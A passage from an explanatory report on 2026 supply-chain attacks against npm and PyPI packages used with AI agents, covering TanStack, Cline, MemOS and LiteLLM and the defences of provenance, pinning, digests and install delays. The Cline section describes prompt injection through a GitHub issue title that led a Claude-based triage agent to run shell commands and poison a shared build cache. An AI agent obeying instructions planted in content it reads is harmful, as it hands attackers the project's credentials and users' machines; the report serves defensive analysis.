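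This signal also depended on the attacker's mistake of breaking the tests. Linsley considers TanStack lucky in this respect, since a more careful attacker could have published silently for hours longer. A stricter rule would accept uploads only from the publishing step, but trusted publishing didn't offer one, and any code in the workflow could obtain a token that npm would accept. Linsley suggests either detecting uploads from unexpected steps or returning to short-lived conventional tokens with a manual review.

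The packages also looked odd. Each contained a disguised program of about 2.3 megabytes that was missing from the package's list of files, and a new optional dependency that pointed to TanStack's own repository on GitHub. OSV explains that the code at that address was in a copy of the repository that the attacker controlled. GitHub serves changes from such copies under the original repository's address, so a reader who checked only the name would have seen nothing wrong. Most of the packages had also had no release since March 15, and then received two within six minutes. Comparing the packages with their previous versions would have revealed all of this, but checking a signature or an attestation does not include that comparison.

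Outsiders noticed the attack. Ashish Kurmi of the security firm StepSecurity opened a public thread on GitHub, *Several npm latest releases are compromised* (2026). A researcher with the username carlini, who had reported one package to npm a few minutes earlier, added a technical description there. The postmortem credits Kurmi with raising the alarm in its summary and carlini in its timeline, but the thread shows that Kurmi opened it.

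Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* puts the delay at 20 to 26 minutes, probably because the two sets of uploads were six minutes apart. According to Appwrite, the security firm Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from others.

Finding all the affected packages took longer. Kurmi (2026) first listed five, carlini listed 14, and TanStack reached the final count of 42 at about 21:00, after scanning all 295 of its packages. The maintainers could not withdraw the bad versions themselves, because npm does not allow this once other packages depend on them. They had to ask npm's security team to remove the files, and Linsley says this added hours when people could still install them. Twenty minutes is quick for human detection, but too slow to protect agent hosts that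 update their adapters at every launch.

### The spread to AI packages and coding agents

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an infected package. It collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. This worm, or self-spreading malware, became known as Mini Shai-Hulud.

The SLSA project counts more than 170 affected packages. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, gives at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI as of May 12, and warns that the numbers differed between trackers and were still changing. They included several packages that developers use with AI:

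- The AI company Mistral AI had infected releases on both registries, including version 2.4.6 of its Python library.
- The PyPI package from Guardrails AI, which developers use to check what a language model produces, was also on the list.
- UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, had 65 affected packages.

These packages are closer to agent deployments than a web-routing library is. An adapter might use Mistral's library to summarize a document. TanStack's own AI library was not affected, because the attack was limited to the repository for its Router and Start products, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*.

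An adapter could become infected without containing any of these libraries. Suppose a developer of the calendar adapter also maintained a website that used TanStack. Installing an infected TanStack package for the website could give the worm the developer's npm credentials, and the worm could then publish a new version of the calendar adapter. To the adapter's users, this would look like an ordinary update, and TanStack would not appear in their list of dependencies.

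Removing the infected package did not necessarily remove the malware. NewMaxx, a small site that relays findings from several security firms, reports that the malware changed the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, and of the editor VS Code. Participants in the GitHub thread mention session-start hooks, which are commands that a coding agent runs at the start of each session. An altered hook can restart the malware after the user reinstalls a clean version of the package. Pinning and digests do not cover these settings because they are not part of the package.

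TanStack had advised anyone affected to replace their credentials. In the thread, carlini warned that the malware appeared to install a background program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it did not. Anyone with this program on their machine would have needed to disable it before revoking the token.

At least one company, the monitoring software maker Grafana Labs, traced a ransom incident to the TanStack packages. In *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company says that the intruders reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

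### Changes after the attack, and what they left open

GitHub has since changed several of the defaults that the attacker used, including two in June that are described in its *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026). Workflows with less trusted triggers can no longer alter the cache that other workflows share, and GitHub's standard download step now refuses by default to fetch outsiders' code under the commonly exploited triggers. Either change would probably have stopped the TanStack attack. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack removed the exploited trigger, switched off its caches and planned to make an automatic workflow scanner mandatory.

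In May, npm also introduced staged publishing. If a project turns it on, each upload waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have blocked the TanStack packages even after the token theft. Npm version 12 disables installation scripts and Git dependencies by default, which prevents the malware from starting on users' machines the way it did.

Most of these changes do less against an attacker who has a maintainer's account. On June 1, such an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. The attacker had pushed a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the repository. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that trusted publishing accepted the packages because it checked the workflow's filename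 but not its branch.

The attestations accurately recorded the temporary branches, so users who required releases to come from the main branch would have rejected these packages. However, the same rule would have accepted TanStack's malicious packages. Maintainers could have added the restriction with an optional npm setting that ties publishing to a protected release environment. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* notes that many maintainers leave the setting blank, and that it works only if they configure both npm and GitHub.

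In September, an attacker compromised an MCP server, dforge-mcp. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, changed the release workflow on the main branch, and published version 0.2.21 with malware. That version was the latest for about 35 minutes. It had valid provenance that named the correct repository and the attacker's commit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarizes the investigation by the security firm CloudSEK.

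This case would have been harder to catch than TanStack, because the release came from the main branch and its source was in the repository. A rebuild from the named commit would have reproduced the malware. Pinning to an earlier version or reviewing the commit would have protected users. CloudSEK also recommends an alert when someone changes the event that starts a release workflow. Here, that change came 14 minutes before the attacker enabled the workflow to publish unattended.

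The malware in dforge-mcp ran when the server started, not during installation, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it. A developer who installed the bad version but never launched it was safe, but an agent host that downloads and starts an adapter in one step would have run the malware immediately. CloudSEK found no evidence that the malware had compromised any organization.

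### The repository name that npm trusted

In October 2026, the security firm Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm decided which repository could publish a package (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing tells npm which repository and workflow file may release the package. Npm stored the repository owner's account name and the repository's own name. GitHub also gives every owner and repository a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them.

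GitHub names can pass from one owner to another. Suppose the calendar team had its repository at "smallteam/calendar" and later renamed its account "bigteam". GitHub could then make the name "smallteam" available again. A stranger could register it, create a repository called "calendar" and add a workflow file with the expected filename. Npm would accept a release from this repository as if it came from the original team. Transferring or deleting a repository could allow the same attack.

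The stranger would not need a password or token from the team, or have to tamper with its code or build machine. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package and repositories it controlled. The resulting release also carried a valid attestation naming the impostor's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that the attestation names the project's expected repository. This check works if the user knows the project has moved. But the impostor has the project's former name, so someone who compares the attestation with an old record would find a match. Comparing the permanent numbers would avoid this.

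Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. GitHub already retires some heavily used names when an owner renames or deletes an account, and Bloom says it counted only packages whose old names a stranger could still claim. Bloom did not publish the list, so users cannot check whether an adapter they have installed is on it.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce the fix until October 2. npm now ties a trusted-publishing configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release. A configuration that npm has not validated this way expires 48 hours after it is created. GitHub's statement does not specify whether this protection covers configurations that had published packages before the change. It is also unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. According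 to Bloom, npm's trusted publishing from GitLab has the same weakness.

Bloom argues that AI agents increase the danger because they install software without a person checking each package. Using data from dozens of organizations, it estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom is a security vendor, and its figures cover packages in general, not tool adapters. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) also relays Bloom's report that it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The package had the flaw, but Bloom does not claim that anyone had replaced it.

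## Cline and MemOS, 2026: releases published outside the build workflow

In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen long-lived publishing token to upload a bad release of Cline, a coding agent. In September, someone did the same to MemOS, a memory system for agents. Such a token lets its holder publish under the project's name from any computer, without using the project's release workflow. The TanStack attacker worked inside that project's workflow, so the malicious packages had valid attestations. The Cline and MemOS releases should have been easier to recognize because they came from outside the workflow, but npm doesn't check where a package was built before installing it.

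### One changed file in Cline 2.3.0

Cline is an agent that writes and edits code at a developer's request, so this case concerns the program that calls tool adapters rather than an adapter itself. Anyone who replaced that program with a hostile one could see everything that passed between the model and the user's connected adapters. Cline is available as a VS Code extension, a JetBrains plugin and a command-line program on npm. The attack affected only the npm package.

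*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Only package.json differed from version 2.2.3; the main program file was byte-for-byte identical. An npm package's package.json lists its name, version and dependencies, and can also contain commands that run during installation. The attacker had raised the version number and added a command that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, for use anywhere on the computer.

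Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), it marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, about eight hours after the attacker had published it. (Deprecation attaches a warning to a version but leaves it available.)

Rizwan calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and the advisory rates the severity as low. Both assessments fit the outcome, since the added command installed OpenClaw without starting it or connecting it to any account. Still, users ended up with a second agent they had not chosen. The command installed the latest version of OpenClaw, so the contents of Cline 2.3.0 did not determine which version users got. If OpenClaw had published a bad release that morning, Cline's users would have received it. The attacker could also have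 used the same token to publish an altered version of Cline itself.

Such a command is less likely to run today because npm 12 blocks installation scripts by default. The blogger Robert, who checked the registry's timestamps, dates that release to July 8 and notes that pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, made the same change in January 2025.

According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, an installation now fails by default if a dependency contains a command of this kind that the user has not approved, so an update that suddenly added one, as Cline's did, would get the user's attention. Since April 2026, pnpm has also ignored releases less than a day old by default. That delay would have covered the whole eight hours, but it was introduced too late to protect Cline's users.

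### The ignored report and the wrong token

The weakness behind the theft involved a workflow that Cline added on December 21, 2025, which used another AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, to sort new GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analyzing it. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and trick Claude into carrying them out, a technique called prompt injection. The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could poison that cache, the same technique later used against TanStack.

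Adnan Khan, who had described cache poisoning on GitHub in 2024, found the problem and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan went public 39 days later, on February 9. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows and started replacing credentials in less than 30 minutes.

The team successfully replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces that carry the VS Code extension. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. Eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0.

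Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a dashboard. It has removed the AI sorting workflow, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and switched npm releases to short-lived identity tokens. npm has supported this method, called trusted publishing, since July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. If Cline had adopted it then and revoked its old tokens, the thief would have had no working token on February 17, although an intruder in the nightly workflow might still have published from there.

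### Comparing the whole package

A company that checked only the digest of Cline's main program after each update would still have installed OpenClaw. That file was identical in versions 2.2.3 and 2.3.0, so the check would have passed. The instruction to install OpenClaw was in the manifest, which the check did not cover.

Unpacking both versions and listing the files that differ, as Cline did after the attack, is more useful than comparing digests of the whole packages. The digests would have differed, but they also differ after every genuine update, if only because the version number changes. Any outsider could have compared the files on the morning of February 17, since both packages were public and the comparison requires neither the source code nor a build. They would have found the same program, with a command to install someone else's software as the only real change. That would have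 looked strange, because going from 2.2 to 2.3 by convention means new features.

Rebuilding the package from source would have been less informative. Version 2.3.0 presumably had no matching commit, so an independent rebuild would have failed, and rebuilds fail too often for that to cause suspicion.

Cline also had to find out whether anyone had misused its credentials earlier. It audited its releases from December 21 onward and used different methods for different channels:

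- For npm, it downloaded and unpacked the packages and compared every file with the source code at the corresponding commit.
- For the VS Code extension, it matched each version in both marketplaces, including nightly versions, with a tag in the repository and a run of the publishing workflow.
- For the JetBrains plugin, it also looked for matching tags and successful runs, although the plugin has a separate repository and its credentials had never been exposed.

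It also traced every commit on the main branch to a team member or a reviewed contribution. The audit found no other unauthorized releases.

Matching releases with workflow runs is a good way to find uploads from outside the workflow, such as version 2.3.0. But it can't detect tampering during an authorized run, which was a real possibility here. An attacker who poisoned the cache would have run code inside the nightly workflow, and any resulting package would have had a normal tag and run. Rizwan credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in those nightly workflows. Comparing files with the source can reveal this kind of tampering, but Cline describes doing so only for npm. Rizwan does not explain how the team compared the main program, a build product that would not normally be in the source, though the team may have rebuilt it. Rebuilding the nightly extensions would have made the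 audit more convincing.

A project could run a scheduled job that lists its npm versions every few minutes and alerts the maintainers to any without a corresponding build workflow run. For Cline, this could have cut the eight hours considerably.

### MemOS: a memory plugin with access to prompts

MemOS is an open-source memory system for language models and agents, developed by MemTensor. One of its components is a tool adapter, a plugin that connects OpenClaw to an online memory service. The plugin retrieves relevant memories before the agent processes a prompt and stores new ones after a run.

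On September 23, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of this plugin on npm and of MemOS's Python package, MemoryOS, on PyPI. The journalist 林 (2026) reports in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* that they were released between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. The security firm Socket published its analysis, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), at 09:16 UTC, almost seven hours after that period began.

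The affected npm versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). On PyPI, only version 2.0.34 was malicious. 林 suggests that the attacker alternated versions to test and improve the malware. A security team that scanned the newest npm version when it was 0.1.22 or 0.1.24 would have found nothing. An agent host that always fetched the latest release could have gone from a clean plugin to an infected one and back within a few hours.

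The malware, a program called sckit, did not use an installation command, so npm's new default did not stop it. The plugin launched sckit when OpenClaw's gateway process started, and again each time the plugin recalled memories for a prompt. The Python version launched sckit as soon as an application loaded the MemOS module.

Sckit searched for passwords, keys and access tokens for services including GitHub, npm, PyPI, Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe, and sent what it found to the attacker's server. The security firm StepSecurity, quoted by The Hacker News, found that the plugin also passed the host process's environment variables, where developers often store credentials, directly to sckit, along with the text of the user's prompt during each recall. SC Media advises users to assume that any secret they typed into a prompt while a malicious version was installed was stolen.

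The attacker did not need new permission to read the prompts. A memory plugin has to receive them to find relevant memories, and the user had agreed to that when installing it. Reviewing the plugin's access again would have revealed no change. A host that monitored its plugins' behavior might have detected that this one had begun launching a separate program that connected to an unfamiliar server.

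Comparing the whole package with version 0.1.20, the last before the attack, would also have exposed the change. 林 reports that the malicious versions contained the sckit program in a hidden folder and a new script to launch it. SC Media adds that the program had builds for Windows, macOS and Linux on two types of processor, which a reviewer would not normally expect in a small JavaScript plugin.

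林 reports that sckit contained functions for publishing infected packages with stolen tokens, but nobody had yet seen it spread to other projects. On the day of the attack, The Hacker News reported that the malicious npm versions were still available. pnpm's one-day delay would have helped only if npm removed them before the delay ended.

### The missing commit in the MemOS releases

According to SC Media, the malicious npm releases came from leason1974, an account that had published legitimate versions before, but their registry records lacked a gitHead value. This field records the source commit from which a package was published. Releases from MemTensor's normal workflow had it, so Socket concluded that the malicious ones had been published outside that workflow and that an attacker had probably taken over the account.

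The Hacker News summarizes a more detailed explanation from SafeDep, another security firm, in which the attacker pushed commits to MemTensor's repositories that made the release workflows leak their npm and PyPI tokens. 林 reports that the malicious commits came through the GitHub account of the same maintainer, leason1974. The explanations are compatible, because an intruder in that GitHub account could have extracted the tokens and published from another machine.

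The missing gitHead helped investigators, but an automatic check for the field would be weak. The publisher's software fills it in and nobody signs it, so a more careful attacker could probably have copied a plausible commit hash from the public repository. Honest developers can also leave it empty, for example by publishing from a folder that is not a copy of the repository.

npm introduced provenance attestations to provide a more reliable record. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explained that most package pages linked to a source repository, but that npm did not verify the link and it did not identify a commit. An attestation fills both gaps, and someone who uploads a package from a laptop with a stolen token can't produce one for the project's official workflow.

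### What npm does when an attestation is missing

Users could not have identified the attack by checking Cline 2.3.0 for an attestation, because the legitimate version 2.2.3 had none either. Cline began adding attestations with version 2.4.0.

It is less clear what MemOS users could have seen. Socket drew attention to gitHead rather than to the disappearance of attestations, which would have been stronger evidence. This suggests that earlier releases had no attestations, but the reports do not confirm this.

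npm would not have stopped the bad releases even if both projects had been publishing attestations, because provenance is optional. npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to look for a green check mark on the package's web page. A package without provenance has no check mark, but a user who installs it from the command line never sees the page. That user has to run a separate audit command after installing the package to check attestations.

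npm's own documentation is confusing about what this command does. The same page warns that it returns an error if a package has "missing or invalid signatures or attestations." But npm's *Generating provenance statements* shows a sample result for 1,267 packages in which only 74 have verified attestations, with no error for the rest.

The warning about missing evidence probably applies to registry signatures, which npm puts on the packages it distributes to show that a file is the one the registry holds. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* confirms that the command reports an error if these signatures are missing. A package uploaded with a stolen token would presumably have a valid registry signature, because npm accepted the upload as authorized.

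In *Run npm audit signatures*, GitHub user vitalik203 posted the command's output for a project with 552 packages. It reported 55 verified attestations and seven invalid ones, but did not flag the hundreds of packages that had none. The seven warnings were probably false alarms, since the only reply advised updating npm. Treating every missing attestation as an error would be impractical when about nine in ten packages lack one, as in this project.

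Ledger's *Package attestation*, a guide for developers, describes the command as a manual check that is run after installation and enforces no policy. The check would have come too late at Cline, where the attacker's command ran during installation. A MemOS user could in principle have run the check after installing the plugin and before starting OpenClaw, unless the host did both in one step.

### Refusing a release with weaker evidence

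A missing attestation is more informative when earlier releases of the same package had one. Version 10.21 of pnpm added a setting, trustPolicy, that uses this. When it is set to "no-downgrade," pnpm refuses any version with weaker evidence about its publication than previous releases had (Kochan, *pnpm 10.21*). Trusted publishing ranks highest, followed by provenance alone, then no evidence.

Suppose the calendar team releases version 1.4 of its adapter through trusted publishing, and a thief later uploads version 1.4.1 with a stolen token. pnpm compares how the two were published and stops the installation. Because it relies on the package's publishing history, it gives some protection even to first-time users, unlike a pin based on a user's own earlier choice.

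The rule also blocks some legitimate releases. A week later, a maintainer might fix a bug for customers still using the 1.3 series and upload version 1.3.1 from a laptop. Although 1.3.1 is a lower version number than 1.4, pnpm would block it because the check goes by publication date, and any earlier release with stronger evidence is enough to block a later one. pnpm cannot distinguish the maintainer's fix from the thief's release. Users can exempt particular packages or versions, or skip the check for releases older than a chosen age.

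The setting is off by default in pnpm 10, and pnpm's current security guide still describes it as opt-in. A smaller npm-compatible installer, aube, applies the rule by default. Some legitimate projects break this rule, and aube's guide *Trust policy downgrades* lists 12 packages that are exempt because their publishing evidence is inconsistent, including the widely used vite, semver and react-redux. According to the guide, these exceptions weaken the protection for all aube users, since a thief with a token for one of those packages would not trigger the alarm. Company mirrors can also cause false alarms if they drop the evidence when they copy a package.

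| Tool | When it checks provenance | What it does if provenance is missing | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm's installer | It does not check | Installs the package | n/a |
| npm's audit command | After installation | Leaves the package out of its count of attested packages | No, the user runs it |
| pnpm with "no-downgrade" | Before installation | Refuses the version if an earlier release had stronger evidence | No |
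| aube | Before installation | Same as pnpm, with 12 packages exempt | Yes |

pnpm's "no-downgrade" rule would not have stopped Cline 2.3.0, because earlier releases had no evidence either. pnpm would presumably still accept that version, even though Cline has published attestations since version 2.4.0, because it compares a release only with earlier ones. Those attestations would expose a repeat of the attack. MemOS would also have passed if its earlier versions had no attestations, because gitHead is not among the kinds of evidence that pnpm describes. The rule would have accepted the TanStack packages too, since they had the project's usual provenance.

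When the rule blocks a version, someone has to decide whether the cause is a theft or a careless release. aube recommends comparing the publisher, commit and release notes with those of the last trusted version, then inspecting the package for unexpected files and new installation commands. Those last two checks would have revealed the changes in MemOS and Cline. But they take time, and an agent host that updates an adapter at launch may have nobody available to do them. Such a host could keep running the last accepted version until someone has looked at the new one.

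## LiteLLM, March 2026: what version pinning protected

LiteLLM passes requests from applications to language model providers, and lets an application use one format for all of them. Developers can use it as a Python library or run it as a gateway, a server shared by a whole organization. The gateway usually holds the organization's keys for several providers, and can also control which agents may use which MCP servers.

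On March 24, 2026, an attacker with a stolen publishing token put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release in the source repository, where the newest version was 1.82.6. Both searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nothing used LiteLLM.

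As with Cline and MemOS, the missing release was a warning sign that installers did not check for. Whether users got the malware depended mostly on whether they, or the developers of the software they used, had already pinned the LiteLLM version.

### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers extracted a privileged token from Trivy's build automation in late February. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke them all at the same time, according to the advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy* (2026). On March 19, the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4.

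LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner during its builds. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses that together exposed the publishing token. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so the build could pick up a malicious version. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries, and the malicious scanner could read them.

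Accounts differ on where the token was stolen. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says it was taken from a GitHub Actions machine, but Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, another build service. LiteLLM is the better authority on where it built its software, and BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) also connects the theft to CircleCI. CircleCI's *Reminder* reports no evidence that the service itself was compromised. The attackers did not need to compromise it, because LiteLLM was already running the scanner there.

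The difference affects which pin would have helped. Many projects run Trivy through a ready-made GitHub component, and they needed to pin that component. Snyk itself notes that LiteLLM installed Trivy with apt, a Linux package installer, without naming a version, so LiteLLM needed to pin the Trivy package.

The attack on Trivy also shows why a version label can be a weak pin. BoostSecurity Labs found that the attackers had altered 75 of the 76 version tags of the GitHub component. A project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag could therefore get new, malicious code. Projects that named a safe commit by its hash, which works much like a digest, still got the safe code. The remaining tag was safe because GitHub had locked it with a feature that prevents changes to releases.

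### How long the malicious versions were available

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, noticed the attack because his laptop almost stopped responding. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that he had not installed LiteLLM himself. The code editor Cursor had launched an MCP server using uvx, a tool that downloads and runs Python packages. The server depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version, and FutureSearch's timeline shows it fetching version 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after the upload.

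Because of a bug in the malware, each new Python process read the same startup file and started another, until the laptop ran out of memory. McMahon opened a public report on GitHub at 11:48.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were available for "about 40 minutes" from 10:39, and Dholakia and Jaff repeat the figure. That would mean PyPI blocked them at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon's public report. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), however, the registry received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Snyk estimates that the packages were available for about three hours.

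PyPI's measurement is the most reliable because PyPI itself quarantined the package. The 40-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's own warning, which covers installs up to 16:00 UTC. The team and PyPI had deleted the bad versions by then.

The download figures also support the longer time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 across all versions. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, or 46 percent of the normal rate. PyPI makes a similar calculation and concludes that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations had no pin and took the latest version. Many installations are automated, so this figure is a poor guide to the share of users. The normal rate is also a weekly average, and the rate on a Tuesday morning may differ.

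### Who received the malware

The table uses LiteLLM's reports to compare users by how they installed the program. It also includes a second attack, on October 21, 2026, when the official container image was no longer safe.

| How the user got LiteLLM | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version from PyPI during the attack | Malicious | Malicious |
| Earlier version, pinned | Clean | Clean |
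| Official container image, newest version | Clean | Malicious |
| Source code from the official repository | Clean | Clean |

In March, users who had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 or an earlier version continued to get that version. Those who installed from source were safe because the attacker had not changed the repository. The official container image was also clean because its build pinned its dependencies and did not take the compromised packages from PyPI. Users who built their own image during the attack and installed LiteLLM without pinning a version could have included the malware in the image.

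Users of the official image were also lucky. The environment that exposed the PyPI token also held container registry credentials, so the attacker could probably have published a malicious image.

Many people got LiteLLM indirectly, as McMahon did. According to LiteLLM, the software that could have brought it in includes agent frameworks and MCP servers. Snyk lists several projects that moved to exclude the bad versions that day, including the agent framework CrewAI and the model-development tools DSPy and MLflow. The coding agent Aider was safe because it had pinned its version of LiteLLM.

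A user's pin on an adapter may not cover the adapter's libraries. Suppose version 1.4 of the calendar adapter uses LiteLLM to summarize meetings and accepts any version from 1.80 upward. A user who pinned the adapter to version 1.4 and first installed it at noon on March 24 would have gotten the genuine adapter and the malicious library. To prevent this, either the developers have to ship the adapter with fixed versions of its libraries, or the user has to lock the versions of the adapter and all its libraries.

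The harm from the March attack is hard to separate from the harm done through Trivy. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a stolen archive of 433,909 files, which the security firm Hudson Rock connected to 2,488 business domains. SOCRadar (2026) says the attackers collected this material over five days, starting with the compromise of Trivy, so the 2,488 domains are not a count of organizations that installed a bad version of LiteLLM from PyPI.

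### The second attack, in October

After March, LiteLLM switched to trusted publishing, signed its container images and restricted publishing to a single account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On October 21, its release pipeline still published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The exposed key led to the theft of three engineers' GitHub tokens. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026), the attacker used one account to change the release pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the workflow records.

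The altered pipeline took its source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. The packages were signed but did not come from LiteLLM's code. Build records for the container image listed the false repository, so a careful provenance check could have caught the extra hyphen.

For more than two and a half hours, the malicious image was also available under the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". The publisher can point such tags at a new image at any time, so even "main-stable" names a channel rather than a fixed image. Users who had pinned an earlier image by its digest would have kept that image.

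### What a digest adds to a version number

A recorded digest lets the installer check the file it receives, which a version number does not. PyPI advises application developers to use lockfiles that contain digests, and warns that pip freeze, which lists installed packages, records only names and versions.

Suppose the calendar team created its lockfile before the attack. The file lists LiteLLM 1.82.6 with its SHA-256 digest, which begins with 164a3ef3 in LiteLLM's published list. When the team builds the adapter on March 24, the installer requests 1.82.6, confirms that the downloaded file's digest matches the one in the lockfile, and installs it. The installer never requests either malicious version.

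Suppose a developer raises the version number to 1.82.8 by hand but leaves the old digest in place. The installer downloads the malicious file and computes its digest, say b7702ea4 (a made-up value). This doesn't match the old digest, so the installer refuses to install the file.

The digest also covers a gap in version pinning on PyPI. One release can contain several files, for example for different operating systems, and the installer chooses the most suitable one. An attacker with a publishing token could add a malicious file to an existing release without changing its version number. The developer Simon Willison reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Newer releases are still vulnerable, but an installer with a complete list of recorded digests would refuse the added file.

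Suppose the team instead refreshes its lockfile at 11:00 on March 24. The updating tool finds 1.82.8 as the newest version on PyPI and records b7702ea4 as the expected digest. Every later installation from this lockfile accepts the malicious file and would reject a clean one. Once PyPI deletes the bad version, anyone downloading directly from PyPI can no longer get it. However, a company cache that kept a copy could keep serving it for weeks, and the digest would match every time.

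The digest checks in pip would have stopped the attack for a team that had recorded its digest beforehand. Snyk argues that they would not have, but this is true only for a team that took its digest from the malicious file. The package also contained a correct list of digests for its own files, as Snyk points out, but this offers no protection because whoever builds a package also writes that list.

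A digest therefore ensures that a team keeps installing the package it accepted, but doesn't show whether that package was safe to accept. Review matters most during an update, when the team accepts a new version and a new digest together. The reviewer then has to compare the packages themselves, as with Cline, or look for a matching release in the repository.

Pinning can also preserve a security flaw. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code and listed them as verified safe. It later reported that versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checked API keys, which could let an attacker interfere with its database queries. Eight of the 20 releases fall within that range, including 1.82.6, which many users had just pinned. These eight were free of the malware, but a gateway that stayed on one of them kept the flaw until its operator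 moved to 1.83.7 or later.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A dependency cooldown is a waiting period before new releases are installed, like pnpm's one-day delay. Users still get updates automatically, but others have time to discover a bad release first. The Python installer uv already had this setting in March, and PyPI expected the standard installer, pip, to add a convenient version in April.

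With a three-day wait, an installation at 10:58 on March 24 could have used only releases from before 10:58 on March 21. Version 1.82.8 would have become eligible on March 27, three days after PyPI deleted it. With a one-hour wait, it would have become eligible at 11:52 on March 24, more than an hour before the quarantine. The wait must be longer than the time the malicious release stays available, which the user cannot know in advance.

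A similar attack hit the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company, soon after the LiteLLM attack. The time for Trivy comes from Robert's timeline of the Trivy attack.

| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4, March | About 2 hours 55 minutes |
| Telnyx on PyPI, March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
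| Cline 2.3.0 on npm, February | About 8 hours |

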